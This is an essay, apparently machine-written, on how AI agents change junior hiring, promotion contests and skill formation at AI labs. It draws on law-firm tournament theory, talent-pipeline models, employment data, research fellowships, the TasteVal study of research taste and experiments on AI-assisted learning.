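The growth argument is less certain as a description of real firms. The legal news site Above the Law reported that the hundred US firms with the highest revenue had just under 93,000 lawyers in total in both 2014 and 2015, and that many of these firms were no larger than in 2009. The arithmetic is sound, so these firms must have changed their promotion rates or their leverage, or perhaps never held them fixed.

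### The critics, and what law firms did next

Kordana, in *Law Firms and Associate Careers* (1995), argued that law firms were not running a promotion contest. Partners can monitor associates easily, because associates record their hours for billing and partners read their drafts anyway. Many associates also never wanted to be partners and came for the training, the salary or a good name on their résumé. Promotion rates also varied widely. Milbank, Tweed made partners of 43% of the associates who joined in 1982 and 7% of those who joined in 1983, and Kordana found no evidence that it had warned the second group. *The Future of the Large Law Firm* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) also found little hard evidence that firms keep the promise the theory attributes to them.

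Kordana argued that the kind of work a firm does determines how many juniors it hires. Lawsuits and mergers involve a lot of paperwork that clients won't pay partners to do, while tax advice involves less. At the firm Paul, Weiss, the litigation department had 2.3 associates per partner and the tax department had 1.3. If a lab likewise hires juniors to do routine work, it has no reason to keep hiring them once agents can do that work and, unlike in Galanter and Palay's account, no promise to existing juniors prevents it from stopping. Unstable promotion rates are good evidence against a strict version of the contest, though associates may still compete for promotion without knowing their odds.

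Kordana also objected that partners would need a contest of their own to keep them working, and that none existed. Thirteen years later, *The Elastic Tournament* (Galanter and Henderson, 2008) described one. By then many firms had added "non-equity" partners, who have the title but do not own a share of the firm, and permanent associates, who are no longer considered for partnership. Firms also hired partners from one another, often several at once, and demoted or removed partners who brought in too little business. A lawyer who wanted to become and remain an owner now had to compete until retirement. According to Vault's *The Quiet Reversal of Up-or-Out*, a growing number of firms now describe permanent counsel, an alternative to partnership, as a long-term career.

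### Contests inside labs and between them

Labs differ considerably from the law firms in *Tournament of Lawyers*. OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "Member of Technical Staff," so there is no obvious equivalent of making partner. A lab doesn't have to dismiss people who fail to advance, and a fast-growing one can create senior posts instead of waiting for someone to retire. In practice, promotion at a lab is closer to a test against a fixed standard, which Lazear and Rosen showed can motivate people as well as a contest can.

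The main prize is also shares in the lab rather than promotion. Suppose two engineers each hold $20 million in their lab's shares, and one of them wins a promotion that brings another $2 million. If the company's value doubles, both gain at least $20 million, whoever was promoted. Their wealth depends mostly on when they joined and how the company does, and only a little on which of them ranks higher. Shares give staff a reason to want the whole lab to succeed, though in a company with thousands of employees one person's effort barely affects the share price.

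Researchers with the same title can still receive different grants of shares, and they compete for things other than money, such as processors for their experiments or a place on the most important project. But much of the contest probably takes place between labs. Anthropic recruited many of its engineers from Google and similar companies. A young researcher may have a more realistic chance of getting a better offer from a rival than of being promoted.

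Law firms went through something similar during the dot-com boom, when associates could earn many times more by joining a start-up. In *How Green Was My Valley?*, Price (2003) studied Silicon Valley firms that took part of their fees in clients' shares. Partnership lost much of its appeal, and more associates left or put in less effort, though they did not take clients with them more often. Price also found that the promotion contest broke down where firms cared more about associates' immediate output than about finding future partners, and where they hired more associates than they could train. The evidence is qualitative and comes from an unusual few years, but some AI researchers now face a similarly large gap between the rewards inside and outside their labs.

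A contest at the hiring stage also has problems. In Lazear and Rosen's model, weaker workers do not choose weaker firms, because everyone does better by joining the firm with the best people. Firms therefore have to screen applicants by their credentials and past work. If labs hire fewer juniors and judge them more strictly at entry, the quality of their hires will depend heavily on whether those credentials still indicate ability.

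### When the prize is a recommendation

Many young economists now spend a year or two as a research assistant before starting a PhD, and Microsoft and Google run similar programs. The pay is low, and assistants work mostly for a strong recommendation letter from the professor in charge. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how AI changes this arrangement.

In the model, professors first decide how much to spend on AI and how many assistants to hire. The assistants, who know their own ability, then decide how hard to work, and each professor writes a good or bad letter. Finally, PhD programs with a fixed number of places choose among the applicants.

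A good letter is informative only if hard work is worthwhile for able assistants but not for weaker ones. Suppose working hard improves an assistant's prospects by $50,000, and the effort costs an able assistant the equivalent of $30,000 and a weaker one $70,000. Only the able assistants will work hard, so a good letter identifies them. If AI cuts these costs to $25,000 and $45,000, both groups will work hard and earn good letters, and the letters will no longer distinguish between them.

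An assistant can also use AI to produce good work with hardly any thought, which Wang calls "effort laundering." As AI gets better at routine tasks, a tidy dataset or clean code becomes almost as likely to come from a weak, idle assistant as from an able, hard-working one. Professors who care about their reputation should then base their letters on assistants' ideas instead.

Because the number of places is fixed, higher productivity doesn't get more people in. If 200 applicants with good letters compete for 100 places, each has a one in two chance. If AI helps 400 applicants earn good letters, the chance falls to one in four, and the assistants may be worse off even though they all produce more. Wang compares this to an arms race.

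Some assistants would get more chance than others to show their ideas. In the model, professors who want a few outstanding papers hire at most one assistant and involve them in the creative work. Those who want many papers automate more and use their assistants to manage the process. These assistants may learn to run agents very well but still have little evidence of the originality that their recommendation letters now depend on.

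The model contains no data, and two of its assumptions fit labs poorly. It assumes a fixed number of places, but a growing lab adds places, which would soften the arms race, although the number of junior places could be nearly fixed or falling. Wang also assumes that AI cannot do novel work without a person. That may not stay true, since OpenAI's researchers already credit Codex with some key insights. If agents can supply ideas too, letters based on ideas will have the same problem as letters based on code. Wang's remedies look more durable because they test the person directly. They include asking assistants to explain their work aloud, watching them write code, and occasionally having them reproduce a result.

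### What a weaker contest would do to safety

A contest gives people a reason not to help each other. In Lazear and Rosen's equation, raising a rival's output by one unit lowers your chance of winning by as much as raising your own output by one unit would increase it. An associate competing with 300 others can ignore this, since one rival's progress hardly changes the associate's chances. On a small research team where two people want the same post, spending an afternoon finding the bug in a colleague's training run could noticeably lower the helper's chance of promotion.

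Competing for promotion can also discourage juniors from objecting to their own team's work. A junior who asks to stop a run because the model is behaving strangely delays the result their manager will judge them on. If they are right, the whole lab benefits, but a prevented accident is hard to see. Competition between labs could make this worse, because a rival lab deciding whom to recruit can see published papers and released models but not confidential warnings. Juniors do gain by finding faults in the work of other juniors they are competing with, which might be useful for safety if colleagues did not attribute every criticism to rivalry.

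People might help each other more and raise problems sooner in a lab with few juniors and no competition for promotion. Owning shares would add to this effect, because a serious accident would cost every shareholder money. Someone who already has several million dollars can also risk annoying a manager by raising a problem.

But the end of the contest could also make speaking up riskier. An associate with a one-in-ten chance of a partnership worth $5 million puts an expected $500,000 at risk by angering a partner. A junior at a lab who is already due to receive $5 million in shares if they stay four years risks ten times as much if they lose the job for objecting. Galanter and Henderson had a similar worry about partners. They feared that lawyers who must keep competing for their place would find it harder to say no to an important client than partners did when partnership was close to permanent.

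How much a junior risks by objecting depends on how easily they could find another job. While several labs are eager to hire the same people, a junior who loses a job may lose little more than some shares and a few weeks. If agents reduce the demand for juniors at all the labs, another job will be hard to find, and the few juniors still employed will have good reason to be careful. A weaker contest for promotion seems likely to make juniors more willing to help one another, but it would make them more willing to object only if they could leave without losing much.

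## Where future senior researchers would come from

Senior researchers retire, move to rivals or start companies, and a lab has to replace them. The replacements normally come through the talent pipeline, the flow of people from junior posts into senior ones. A lab that stops hiring juniors immediately saves money and its seniors' time, but it runs short of candidates for senior posts years later, when the juniors it never hired would have been ready for promotion. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, had this in mind when he called firing juniors because AI can do their jobs "the dumbest thing I've ever heard."

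Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) quote Garman in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* and then examine the problem with a mathematical model. In their model, managers stop hiring juniors even when they can foresee the shortage.

### Replacing the seniors who leave

The firm in the model must complete a fixed number of tasks each period, which it divides between seniors and juniors. A senior completes more tasks than a junior. At the end of the period, a share d<sub>h</sub> of the seniors and a share d<sub>l</sub> of the juniors leave. A junior who had work to do has probability q of learning enough to become a senior.

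A firm with N<sub>h</sub> seniors and N<sub>l</sub> juniors therefore loses d<sub>h</sub>N<sub>h</sub> seniors and gains q(1 − d<sub>l</sub>)N<sub>l</sub> new ones. The senior group stays the same size when the two are equal, which gives the long-run ratio of juniors to seniors:

S\* = N<sub>l</sub> / N<sub>h</sub> = d<sub>h</sub> / [q(1 − d<sub>l</sub>)]

In one of the paper's simulations, 41% of seniors leave each period (d<sub>h</sub> = 0.41), 79% of juniors learn the job (q = 0.79), and half of the juniors who learn it leave (d<sub>l</sub> = 0.5). About 40 of every 100 juniors therefore become seniors. A firm with 100 seniors needs 104 juniors to replace the 41 seniors who leave, so S\* is 1.04 and the firm is only just a pyramid, with slightly more juniors than seniors. The model does not specify how long a period lasts, but five years is a reasonable reading, because 41% of seniors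 would leave in that time if 10% left each year.

The formula does not include the number of tasks each person can do. If AI doubles everyone's output, the firm needs half as many seniors. Half as many seniors then leave in each period, so half as many juniors are enough to replace them. The firm becomes smaller, but its ratio of juniors to seniors stays the same.

The speed of learning determines how many juniors it takes to produce one senior. If AI tutoring raised q to 0.95, the firm would need only 86 juniors per 100 seniors, and its staffing would change from a pyramid to a diamond. Friebel and colleagues analyze only faster learning, but q could also fall if juniors relied on agents instead of thinking for themselves, as some experiments with students suggest. At a q of 0.4, the firm would need 205 juniors per 100 seniors. Two labs with the same agents could therefore need very different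 numbers of juniors, depending on how the juniors use the agents.

### One junior, then forty

A firm can take a long time to reach this ratio. In the simulation, the firm has 100 tasks. At first, a senior does 1.4 tasks per period and a junior does 1. AI then raises these figures to 2.42 and 1.02.

| | Before AI | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 41 | 41 | 24 | 30 | 29 |
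| Tasks done by seniors | 57 | 99 | 59 | 73 | 70 |
| Juniors | 43 | 1 | 40 | 26 | 30 |
| Juniors per senior | 1.04 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.87 | 1.04 |

In period 1 the firm still has its 41 seniors, who can now do 99 of the 100 tasks, so it has work for just one junior. By period 2, 41% of the seniors have left and almost nobody is ready to replace them. The 24 who remain do 59 tasks, and the firm has to hire 40 juniors for the rest. Enough of them become seniors that the firm cuts its junior staff again in period 3. The swings get smaller, and the firm ends up with its old ratio of juniors to seniors and about 25 fewer people.

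These figures are close to the most extreme that the simulation allows. If each senior could do 2.44 tasks instead of 2.42, the firm would have no work for juniors in period 1. If each senior could do only 1.9 tasks, the firm would keep 22 juniors in period 1 and need 37 in period 2, which is a disruption but not a collapse. If seniors became about four times as productive as juniors, the swings would grow instead of shrinking, and the firm would alternate permanently between hiring many juniors and hiring none.

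Friebel and colleagues call people who look for their first job in period 1 a "lost cohort" because they find almost no openings and so never learn the work. People who start one period later have 40 posts to choose from. In a version of the model where seniors and juniors need each other's work, the few hired in period 1 are fortunate because they reach senior rank when seniors are scarce and well paid.

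The firm also loses value if some of its seniors' experience is specific to it. An excellent, experienced researcher from another lab may not know why the training code has an odd workaround, or which promising idea failed two years ago. In the model, a senior hired from outside completes σ fewer tasks per period than one the firm promoted. If σ were 0.4, the outsider would complete 2.02 tasks and the insider 2.42. Home-grown seniors are then worth more to the firm than it pays them, and the firm's value falls whenever it has fewer of them.

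Even so, the firm does not hire extra juniors in period 1 to prevent the shortage. An extra junior with nothing to do costs a full wage now, and in the model the later benefit is worth less than that wage. The firm is also better off overall than before AI arrived, because AI saves it so much labor. Graduates bear most of the losses, and managers who care only about the firm's value have no reason to protect them.

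### How well the model fits a lab

A fixed number of tasks is a fair assumption for an audit firm but a poor one for a lab, which always has more experiments to try. If the firm's work had grown by 43% in period 1, it could have kept all its juniors. Friebel and colleagues also solve a version of their model in which cheaper production attracts new firms. If customers want much more of the product at the lower price, the cycle starts with a boom in junior hiring, and the freeze comes once those juniors have become seniors.

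Labs also grow much faster than anything in the model. If the number of seniors has to grow by a share g in each period, the required ratio of juniors to seniors becomes (d<sub>h</sub> + g) / [q(1 − d<sub>l</sub>)]. A lab that wanted to double its senior staff in five years by promoting its own juniors would need 3.6 juniors per senior. Anthropic tripled its whole staff in about a year. It could not have promoted that many experienced people from within, so it had to recruit them elsewhere.

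In period 2 the simulated firm gets all its work done with 24 seniors because 2.4 juniors can stand in for one senior. That substitution may work for checking invoices, but forty juniors cannot decide which research direction deserves a month of a lab's computing power as well as one person who has seen several such directions fail. A shortage of seniors would therefore hurt a lab more than it hurts the simulated firm.

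In the model, AI makes people more productive but never replaces senior workers. For an AI lab, this may be the assumption least likely to hold, since OpenAI has said it aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. If agents can do senior researchers' work, a lab will not be harmed by having trained too few of them.

The model also leaves out other industries. All its firms adopt AI and freeze hiring at the same time, and nobody else trains senior staff for them. AI labs have so far been able to recruit people whom large technology companies and universities trained for their own purposes.

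### Entry-level hiring since 2022

Researchers disagree about whether a lost cohort already exists outside the labs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks, and compares workers of the same age across the groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them,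 rather than letting them go.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so high borrowing costs are a weak explanation for its recent growth.

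Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. They searched job advertisements for firms that were recruiting somebody to build generative AI into their work, and identified 10,433 such adopters among about 281,000 firms. They used 65 million workers' résumés to count junior and senior staff at each firm. Up to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at the other firms, while senior employment showed no break in trend. The fall came mostly from adopters hiring fewer juniors, since the juniors they already employed became less likely to leave.

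The fall in junior hiring began within months of ChatGPT's release, when the tools could do little of a junior's job unaided, so it is doubtful that AI was already replacing junior workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do soon. They cannot test this with their data, but Hassabis and Amodei were saying similar things about their own labs at Davos. If firms expected too much of AI, the fall may be temporary.

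Evidence from Denmark points the other way. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in eleven occupations that included software developers and legal professionals. They asked whether employers encouraged AI chatbot use and linked the answers to government records of jobs and pay. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but neither their employment nor hiring had fallen faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out any above 2%.

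This is a better test than comparing occupations because it separates firms that use AI from firms that could but don't. It also measures adoption more directly than job advertisements do. But the records stop in December 2024, when most of these workers were using chatbots to draft text or answer questions. An agent that works alone for several hours is a closer substitute for a junior, and we can infer little about such agents from the Danish results.

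*Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that advertisements for junior jobs in exposed occupations fell more than those for senior jobs, but that the two began to diverge in 2021–22, with no break in the trend when ChatGPT appeared. How easily people could do a job from home explained the difference. The safest reading of these studies is that young people's prospects in such occupations got worse, that AI's effect before 2025 may have been small, and that its effect since then is probably larger but still unmeasured.

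### Graduate intake at law and consulting firms

The Big Four accounting and consulting firms hired 6,500 graduates and apprentices in Britain in 2023 and 5,400 in 2025, according to Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* (2025). KPMG accounted for about two-fifths of the drop. Its intake fell by a third, from 1,399 to 942, according to HRreview's *Big Four accounting firms slash graduate hiring*.

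HRreview linked the cuts partly to AI, and Oman Observer to a decline in advisory work. People Matters reported that PwC's UK head, Marco Amitrano, mentioned both but called the weak economy "the single biggest factor" in his firm's lower intake. PwC also planned to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by almost a third over three years, according to internal documents described by Fortune (2025).

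In 2026, law firms began to name AI as the cause of cuts in junior hiring. LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) reported that in May MinterEllison became the first major Australian firm to say AI was reducing its graduate hiring. In Israel, half of the large law firms expect to take fewer trainees in the March 2027 recruitment round because AI tools have changed what trainees do, a reduction of dozens of places in total, according to שפיר's Globes article *בגלל ה-AI* (2026). An analysis in The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) found that vacancies for paralegals, who do routine legal work but are not qualified lawyers, had fallen by more than 60% since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors kept growing.

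A firm's own explanation deserves some doubt, because "we use AI" sounds better to clients than "we have less work." But these firms resemble the one in the model more closely than a lab does, because their clients bring a limited amount of work and much of a senior's knowledge concerns particular clients and colleagues. If the model is right, some of them will be short of experienced staff in the early 2030s and will compete for the few graduates who were trained.

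### Fewer juniors at Anthropic, or a smaller share

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's researchers, found from employment records that junior posts made up a shrinking share of technical hiring, a trend that engineers' LinkedIn profiles could not show. The share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, and the junior share of existing technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

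A company growing this fast can have more juniors even as their share of its staff falls. If Anthropic's technical staff tripled along with the rest of the company, it now has 42 juniors for every 21 it had before, far more than the one junior in the simulation. But the number of juniors it hires each year has probably fallen. Their share of technical hires dropped from 27% to 9%, so total technical hiring would have had to triple to keep that number steady. The hiring dates that BestHub gives for Anthropic's engineers suggest an increase of about a third between 2025 and the first half of 2026.

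According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), the Guardian noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November and quoted researchers who questioned the study's motives and framing. The percentages come from personnel records and are hard to fake, but the explanation for them rests more on managers' accounts of their own decisions. Anthropic's wealth may also account for part of the fall.

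### Hiring people whom others trained

Suppose a lab spends $500,000 in salary and senior researchers' time to turn a graduate into an independent researcher, who is then worth $1.5 million more than their pay to whichever lab employs them. Training is worthwhile for the industry. But if there is a three-in-four chance that the researcher will move to a rival, the lab that pays for the training can expect to gain only $375,000 from it, so it does better to let other labs train people and then outbid them.

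This problem is starkest in the basic version of Friebel and colleagues' model, where firms can hire any number of seniors at the going wage. The number of juniors a firm trains today therefore has no effect on its own future profits, so no firm gains by maintaining the supply of seniors they all depend on. Firms have less reason to poach when experience is useful only at the firm where it was gained, because outsiders are then worth less to them. But the labs recruit from Google and similar companies, which suggests that they don't think outsiders are worth much less.

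Those companies may now be training fewer people themselves. Friebel and colleagues examined 618,471 job advertisements posted by 55 technology companies from 2018 through 2025. After 2022, more of the companies went a full quarter without advertising any jobs for people with two years' experience or less, and the ratio of junior to senior advertisements fell. The comparison cannot show that AI was the reason.

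A decline of this kind would take a long time to reach the labs. The median Anthropic engineer had about twelve years of experience when they joined, so they started work around 2014. If technology companies began training fewer people in 2023, a lab that hires engineers with that much experience would not notice until about 2035, because it could still recruit people who started before the decline.

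### What fellowships supply

AI safety research has no comparable pool of experienced researchers, because few people worked on it twelve years ago. Many researchers enter the field through fellowships, which are short periods of paid research under an experienced mentor. The largest is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), MATS fellows do twelve weeks of full-time research, with a stipend of $1,250 a week and another $2,000 a week for computing. They can apply to extend their work by six to twelve months, and many go on to jobs at labs.

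Fellowships avoid part of the poaching problem because donors pay for much of the training. MATS, for example, runs largely on philanthropic money, so it loses nothing when a lab hires its fellows. Labs also run their own programs. By an estimate that cleverhack cites, the Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or a little over 30 people. A fellowship that selective seems mainly to identify people who are already good.

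MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about what the field needs. They said the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Organizations had money for juniors but nobody to guide them, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. The best evidence that a candidate needed little supervision was a recommendation from a trusted researcher who had worked with them. A common complaint about academic references was that "every professor says their students are brilliant."

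A fellowship supplies such a recommendation and some practice. But the interviewees found that three months was often too short to tell whether somebody could work independently or only did well under close supervision. MATS has since added a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own agenda. It has up to 30 places a year, with salaries from $155,000 to $285,000. The residency gives researchers closer to the amount of time a junior post used to provide, but very few people can get one.

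Fellowships also can't prepare people for some of the safety work inside labs. According to MATS Research, labs separate research on new safety methods from the job of building those methods into a model without making it worse at other tasks. They fill the building jobs mostly with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Outsiders can't practice this work because they have no access to those systems. If a lab hires few junior engineers now, it will later have fewer people who could move into these jobs.

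The supply of mentors also limits fellowships. Many mentors are senior researchers at the labs, so a fellowship uses the same scarce hours that a junior employee would. It can spread those hours over more candidates and share the cost, but it can't create more mentors until some of its fellows become senior.

### If machines gain judgement first

This assumes that labs will still need senior researchers by the time the juniors they didn't hire would have become senior. If that takes five years, a lab that stopped hiring juniors in 2026 would run short of senior researchers around 2031. But if agents can choose problems and judge results by then, there will be no shortage, and a more cautious lab will have gained very little from the money it spent on training juniors.

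In period 2 of the simulation, the 24 remaining seniors could do all 100 tasks without juniors if each did 4.1 tasks instead of 2.42. If the firm never hired another junior, it would lose 10% of its seniors each year, and the rest would have to become 11% more productive each year to compensate. Agents improved far faster than that in 2026 on well-defined tasks, but the argument depends on whether they are improving as quickly at the work that makes somebody senior.

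*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of that work, called experimental research taste. This is the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The study used eight new research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested described each experiment to a coding agent, read the results, and decided what to try next. The coding agent wrote all the code and was the same in every run. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one processor.

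Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If that attempt needs 40 hours of computation to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The best models' multiplier had doubled every fourteen months until December 2025, and about every three months since.

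This result is striking for a lab because it pays senior researchers partly to choose experiments well. But the models' final scores, regardless of how much computation they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The models are quickly getting better at reaching a good answer with little computation, but are improving more slowly at finding better answers.

Every task also had a clear score, whereas real research seldom has a reliable one. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared transcripts from the strongest human experts with those from Claude Fable 5.1, and the experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. They first measured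 how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 classified model submissions to TasteVal contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this shouldn't count heavily against the models. More importantly, TasteVal gave everyone the problem, so it did not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on. That is the part of a senior researcher's job that juniors take longest to learn. TasteVal also did not test work on large clusters or research that depends on coordinating with other people.

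As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies AI timelines. This moved the median date for AI that far surpasses humans from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation. On either date, a graduate hired in 2026 would still be a junior.

A lab's managers can't know which date is right, and the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If they train juniors and the machines arrive early, they have wasted some salaries and some of their seniors' time. If they don't and the machines arrive late, they will need senior researchers whom nobody trained, and so will their rivals. Under the model's assumptions, a firm would still take that risk because its juniors can eventually fill in for missing seniors, but a lab has less reason to count on this.

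The argument about time also concerns only how much research gets done. People who have run experiments themselves still have to assess whether the AI systems' judgement is good. Jaffe and Sherburn needed 24 such people to measure Opus 5.5, and checked by hand every submission that their AI auditor flagged for cheating.

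## How researchers learn judgement when agents do the practice work

A textbook can advise researchers to check for random variation before believing a result, as the experts in the TasteVal study did. But a researcher probably takes that advice more seriously after announcing an improvement that disappeared when a colleague repeated the run. Much of a senior researcher's judgement is tacit knowledge of this kind, which people gain by doing the work and nobody has written down. Juniors used to pick it up during the chores that labs now give to agents.

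### What a junior learns from a failed run

Suppose a junior researcher's training run keeps crashing. They suspect the new code, then the processors, and finally find a corrupted data file. They will recognize that fault sooner next time, because they tried several explanations and quickly found out which were wrong. A senior colleague nearby might also suggest checking the data first, a habit the junior researcher could have taken a year to develop alone.

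During the search, the junior also learns things they weren't looking for. One engineer told Anthropic that debugging by hand means reading a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help with the problem, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works."

There is some evidence that junior staff learn more when they work near senior colleagues. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large American company that closed its offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat with experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. Other employers were more likely to hire them away.

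### When the surgeon can operate alone

Surgical training went through a similar change when hospitals bought robots. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, spent two years watching surgeons and their residents, the junior doctors training under them. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who works alongside the senior surgeon in a traditional operation and does some of the delicate cutting herself. Six months later, she assists at a robotic operation. The surgeon controls all the robot's arms from a console, so he can do everything alone. She is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours, and if she slips, he can take back control by tapping a screen. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery.

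No hospital in this account intended to train fewer surgeons. The surgeon knew that the resident needed practice, but he also knew that she would be slower and make more mistakes, so he did what seemed best for that day's patient.

*Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane's academic paper on the research, combines observation at five sites with interviews at 13 leading hospitals. Only a minority of residents became competent with the robot, and they did it by bending the rules. They specialized early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed in the abstract, and operated near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the rules required. Some sought departments where the senior surgeons knew less about robots and were more willing to let residents operate. The profession ended up with narrower specialists and too few experts.

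Beane also describes an investment bank, studied by Callen Anthony, where junior analysts only fetched software-generated company valuations and senior partners had begun to interpret them without the juniors. One group ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. The work took longer and contained mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. The group also discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

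A senior researcher with a team of agents is in much the same position as the surgeon at the console. The senior no longer needs a junior's help, and handing over part of an experiment slows it down. But an operation has one patient, while a junior at a lab can train a small model and get it wrong without harming anyone, so juniors can still make plenty of attempts if they have the computing power. They are more likely to lack a senior who has a reason to look at the results.

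### Supervising work that one no longer does

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considered chemical plants and similar industries, where operators who used to control the process by hand now watched a computer do it and took over when something went wrong. Taking over a failing system requires more skill than running one that is working normally, yet the operators had stopped practising.

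Operators of automated plants lost knowledge as well as dexterity. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they develop it only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators taught about the plant in a classroom, without practical exercises, will not understand or remember much. The automated plants of the time worked because former manual operators were watching them, and later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. The most successful systems might therefore need the most investment in training, since their operators would hardly ever have to step in.

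Most senior researchers in 2026 learned their trade before agents could do much of the work, so labs still rely on the equivalent of former manual operators. A lab could stop training people and notice no problem for years. Some senior researchers have also largely stopped practising. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

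An observational study of colonoscopy at several centers, cited in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), gives a rough indication of how much skill people might lose. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

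A plant operator may have only minutes to act, but a researcher whose agent fails can usually stop and spend a day relearning what they need. An Anthropic engineer who admitted to losing coding skills expected that they "could come back if they ever needed to." That is plausible for someone who once had the skills, but it doesn't help a person who never learned them or who no longer notices that the agent has failed.

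### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

The most relevant experiment on people who never learned a skill is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen, who was on a fellowship at Anthropic, and Alex Tamkin, who works there. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing.

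Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that could write the full solution to both tasks. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible. Afterwards, all 52 took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If scores were normally distributed, the average programmer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391).

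The gap was largest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognize them. A person needs the same skill to tell when an agent's code is wrong.

Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
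|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69%, slightly better than the group without AI, and the other twelve averaged 33%. The two with the highest scores had let the assistant write their code, as the people in the first row did, but then spent a few more minutes asking how the code worked.

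These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked good questions may have been better programmers who would have done well anyway. Random assignment supports only the overall gap. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so we don't know how long that gap lasted. More than half the programmers had at least seven years' experience, so most were not juniors, though the gap appeared at every level of experience.

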